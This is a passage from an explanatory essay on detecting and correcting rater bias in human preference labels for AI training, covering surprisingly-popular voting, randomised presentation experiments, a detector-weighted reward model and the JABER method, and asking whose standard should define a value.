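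Across 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Many of the questions were unusually hard for a majority to get right. Each capitals question named the state's largest city, which is often a tempting wrong answer, and the researchers chose the general-knowledge questions so that majorities in a pilot had been wrong on about half of them. The gain would probably be smaller where majorities are usually right.

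None of these questions asked for a preference. The art professionals did give each work a thumbs up or down and predict how others would respond, but Prelec and colleagues did not use those answers in the paper. They still suggest that the method applies to panel decisions about artistic merit. Later work also assumes that a correct answer exists. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings with a correct order, and *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) adapts it to voters who may answer strategically.

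Suppose that 40% of raters prefer concise answers, but people expected only 25% to. If the raters are reporting their tastes, the gap shows that more of them like brevity than people expected, but this doesn't make concise answers better. The method is better suited to the factual part of a preference label. Researchers could ask raters whether the salt claim is true and how they expect others to answer, and ask separately which answer they prefer.

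### Experiments that change the presentation

Researchers can also create outside information by showing the same content in different ways. Suppose 1,000 raters compare the pasta answers, and a coin flip decides which side of the screen A appears on. If 46% choose A when it is on the left and 30% when it is on the right, the raters favor the answer on the left. If A had always been on the right, this bias would have worked against A in every comparison, and the researcher would have recorded 30% without seeing any problem.

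The best estimate here is the average, 38%, because there is no reason to trust the result from one side of the screen more than the other. FactorBT also assumes that position is irrelevant. The experiment corrects only for position, so the 38% still includes the length bias.

Other changes require researchers to decide which condition to trust. If raters favour an answer more when they see which company made it, most researchers would trust the ratings given without the name. Length is harder to deal with because making an answer longer always adds something to it. If raters prefer the longer version, the researcher has to judge whether the extra words were worthless.

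Time limits raise the same question. Researchers only record response times and gaze, but they can assign time limits at random and so measure how time affects choices. Suppose 62% of raters choose B when given 30 seconds and 45% when given five minutes. Trusting the second figure more assumes that more thought brings raters closer to what they really want. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure, and raters with more time are more likely to read as far as the false sentence about salt. For a matter of taste, however, extra time might lead them to favour whatever is easiest to justify.

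Paying raters for correct answers can help distinguish careless errors from sincere mistakes. If accuracy rises with pay, lack of effort caused some of the errors. But a rater who sincerely believes a wrong answer will give it regardless of the bonus. Comparing ratings with and without pay, or with and without a time limit, therefore can't reveal a bias that is equally strong in both conditions.

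### Weighting choices by a bias detector

Horter and colleagues use a language model to judge which choices reflect a known cognitive bias. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read that Linda was a politically active student. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although this is impossible. For each choice, the detector estimates a probability D that such a bias influenced it, and the choice gets its own reliability parameter:

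β = σ(k(θ − D))

θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k is how sharply β falls around it. With the settings for the larger of two datasets, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. A low β makes a label count for little but never reverses it. If one correct label has a β of 0.95 and three biased labels have 0.05 each, the correct label initially affects the scores almost seven times as much as the three biased labels combined.

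The tests used simulated labels rather than human ones. Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases and turned each into a choice between the correct answer and the answer that the bias would produce. They usually simulated three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, which was right 42.4% of the time before this training. The table shows how often it was right afterwards.

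| Biased labels per correct label | Standard training | Weighted by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Standard training reproduced the majority's bias almost perfectly. Lowering β for every label made no real difference, because it weakened the correct labels as much as the biased ones. In a smaller test on 21 questions from another dataset, the weighted model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for standard training.

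The detector has to assess the rater's choice as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based the weights only on how likely a question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than with standard training. All the labels on a question had the same weight, so those from the biased majority still outweighed the rest.

The gains also depended on how well the detector recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 bias types where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time.

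For some types, the detector consistently identified the correct answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues found and reversed these cases using 20 labelled examples of each type. They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers. The method therefore needs outside information, though much less than labelling every item would take. Without it, a detector that is consistently wrong would look the same as one that is consistently right.

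The tests are also easier than real preference data because each pair contains one correct answer and one biased answer, so recognising the bias is enough to identify the correct answer. Two chatbot answers may differ in accuracy, tone and detail, and a rater who chooses the longer one may be biased or may have a good reason. A language model that has learned people's preference for longer answers may not flag the choice even when it is biased.

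### Tracking the chance of a common error

Yang and colleagues' method, JABER, tracks the probability of each combination of a right or wrong label and a present or absent shared bias, rather than trying to identify individual biased choices. After each new judgment, it compares the expected costs of accepting the label, asking for another review, getting a fresh label, sending the item to a final arbiter and leaving it unresolved.

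In the earlier example, reviewers were equally likely to approve a right label without the bias and a wrong label with it, so the probability that the label was right settled at 84%. Only evidence that the bias affects differently can move JABER's estimate further. Suppose that, without the bias, a second source has log-odds of 2 of approving a right label and -2 of approving a wrong one, and that the bias adds 1 to the log-odds for a wrong label. The source then approves a right label without the bias 88% of the time and a wrong label with the bias 27% of the time. One approval raises the 84% to 95%, and one rejection lowers it to 47%. But if the bias adds 4, the source approves both kinds of label 88% of the time, and even a thousand of its judgments would leave the probability at 84%.

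Yang and colleagues found that agreement among AI judgments was uninformative on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of comparisons with human preference labels. Further AI judgments agreed with the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Collecting more of them was not worth the resources it used.

They also ran an experiment on factual claims with AI judges, keeping the content fixed and changing the instructions. The judges saw a background text that could contain a false statement. Some had to check the claim independently, while others had to rely on the text unless they found explicit evidence against it. The final arbiter did not see the text and searched for its own evidence. In one case, the text gave a publication date for *The Hobbit* that was one day late. A review and a fresh label both supported the wrong verdict, and JABER's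 probability for that verdict reached 76%. JABER still sent the claim to the arbiter, which restored the right verdict.

Over 40 test claims, JABER made no errors and a version that ignored shared bias made one, a difference too small to show that JABER is more accurate. Yang and colleagues also planted the misleading text themselves, hid it from the arbiter, and set the model's parameters using 16 other claims with known answers. With real raters, someone would have to find a source of evidence free of the shared bias, or at least know how strongly the bias affects that source.

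Tracking the raters' shared bias adds little when outside information is cheap. In a test on health questions, a fresh label based on a reference passage was right 92.5% of the time and cost about the same as another review. JABER and the simpler methods all requested the fresh label immediately.

### Who sets the standard for a value

We can check with a thermometer whether salt offsets the effect of altitude on water's boiling point, but not how much the cooking tips are worth. If experts and ordinary raters weight the tips differently, the trusted-label formula still produces a corrected average, but that average reflects what the experts value, and the difference between the groups isn't necessarily an error by either one.

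Frankel and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and correct an AI model's labels to match. Horter and colleagues instead use an AI model to choose which human labels to discount, which is why they worry about paternalism. Both approaches can be reasonable, since people are the natural authority on what they like but not on the probability that Linda is a bank teller. Many preference labels mix the two kinds of judgment.

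*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a third standard, the preference of the whole population, and treats each rater's label as a random draw from it. A preference for longer responses that everyone shares is therefore part of the target. Error arises when the group of raters differs from the population, and the remedy is better sampling.

Suppose ordinary raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, a representative sample of users 58%, experts 45%, and the original raters 52% after they have had time to reconsider. The correction would be 4 points if the standard is the users' choices, 17 if it is the experts', and 10 if it is the raters' reconsidered choices. More data would make each figure more precise but would not show which one to use. Choosing the standard is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and somebody has to make it before the correction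 begins.

Developers can reduce the disagreement between raters and a panel of physicists by correcting the raters' false beliefs about salt and then asking them again. But if some raters still choose the answer with the tips, the panel's preference for the accurate answer does not prove them wrong. Developers who train on the panel's labels anyway should disclose that they chose whose preferences the chatbot follows.
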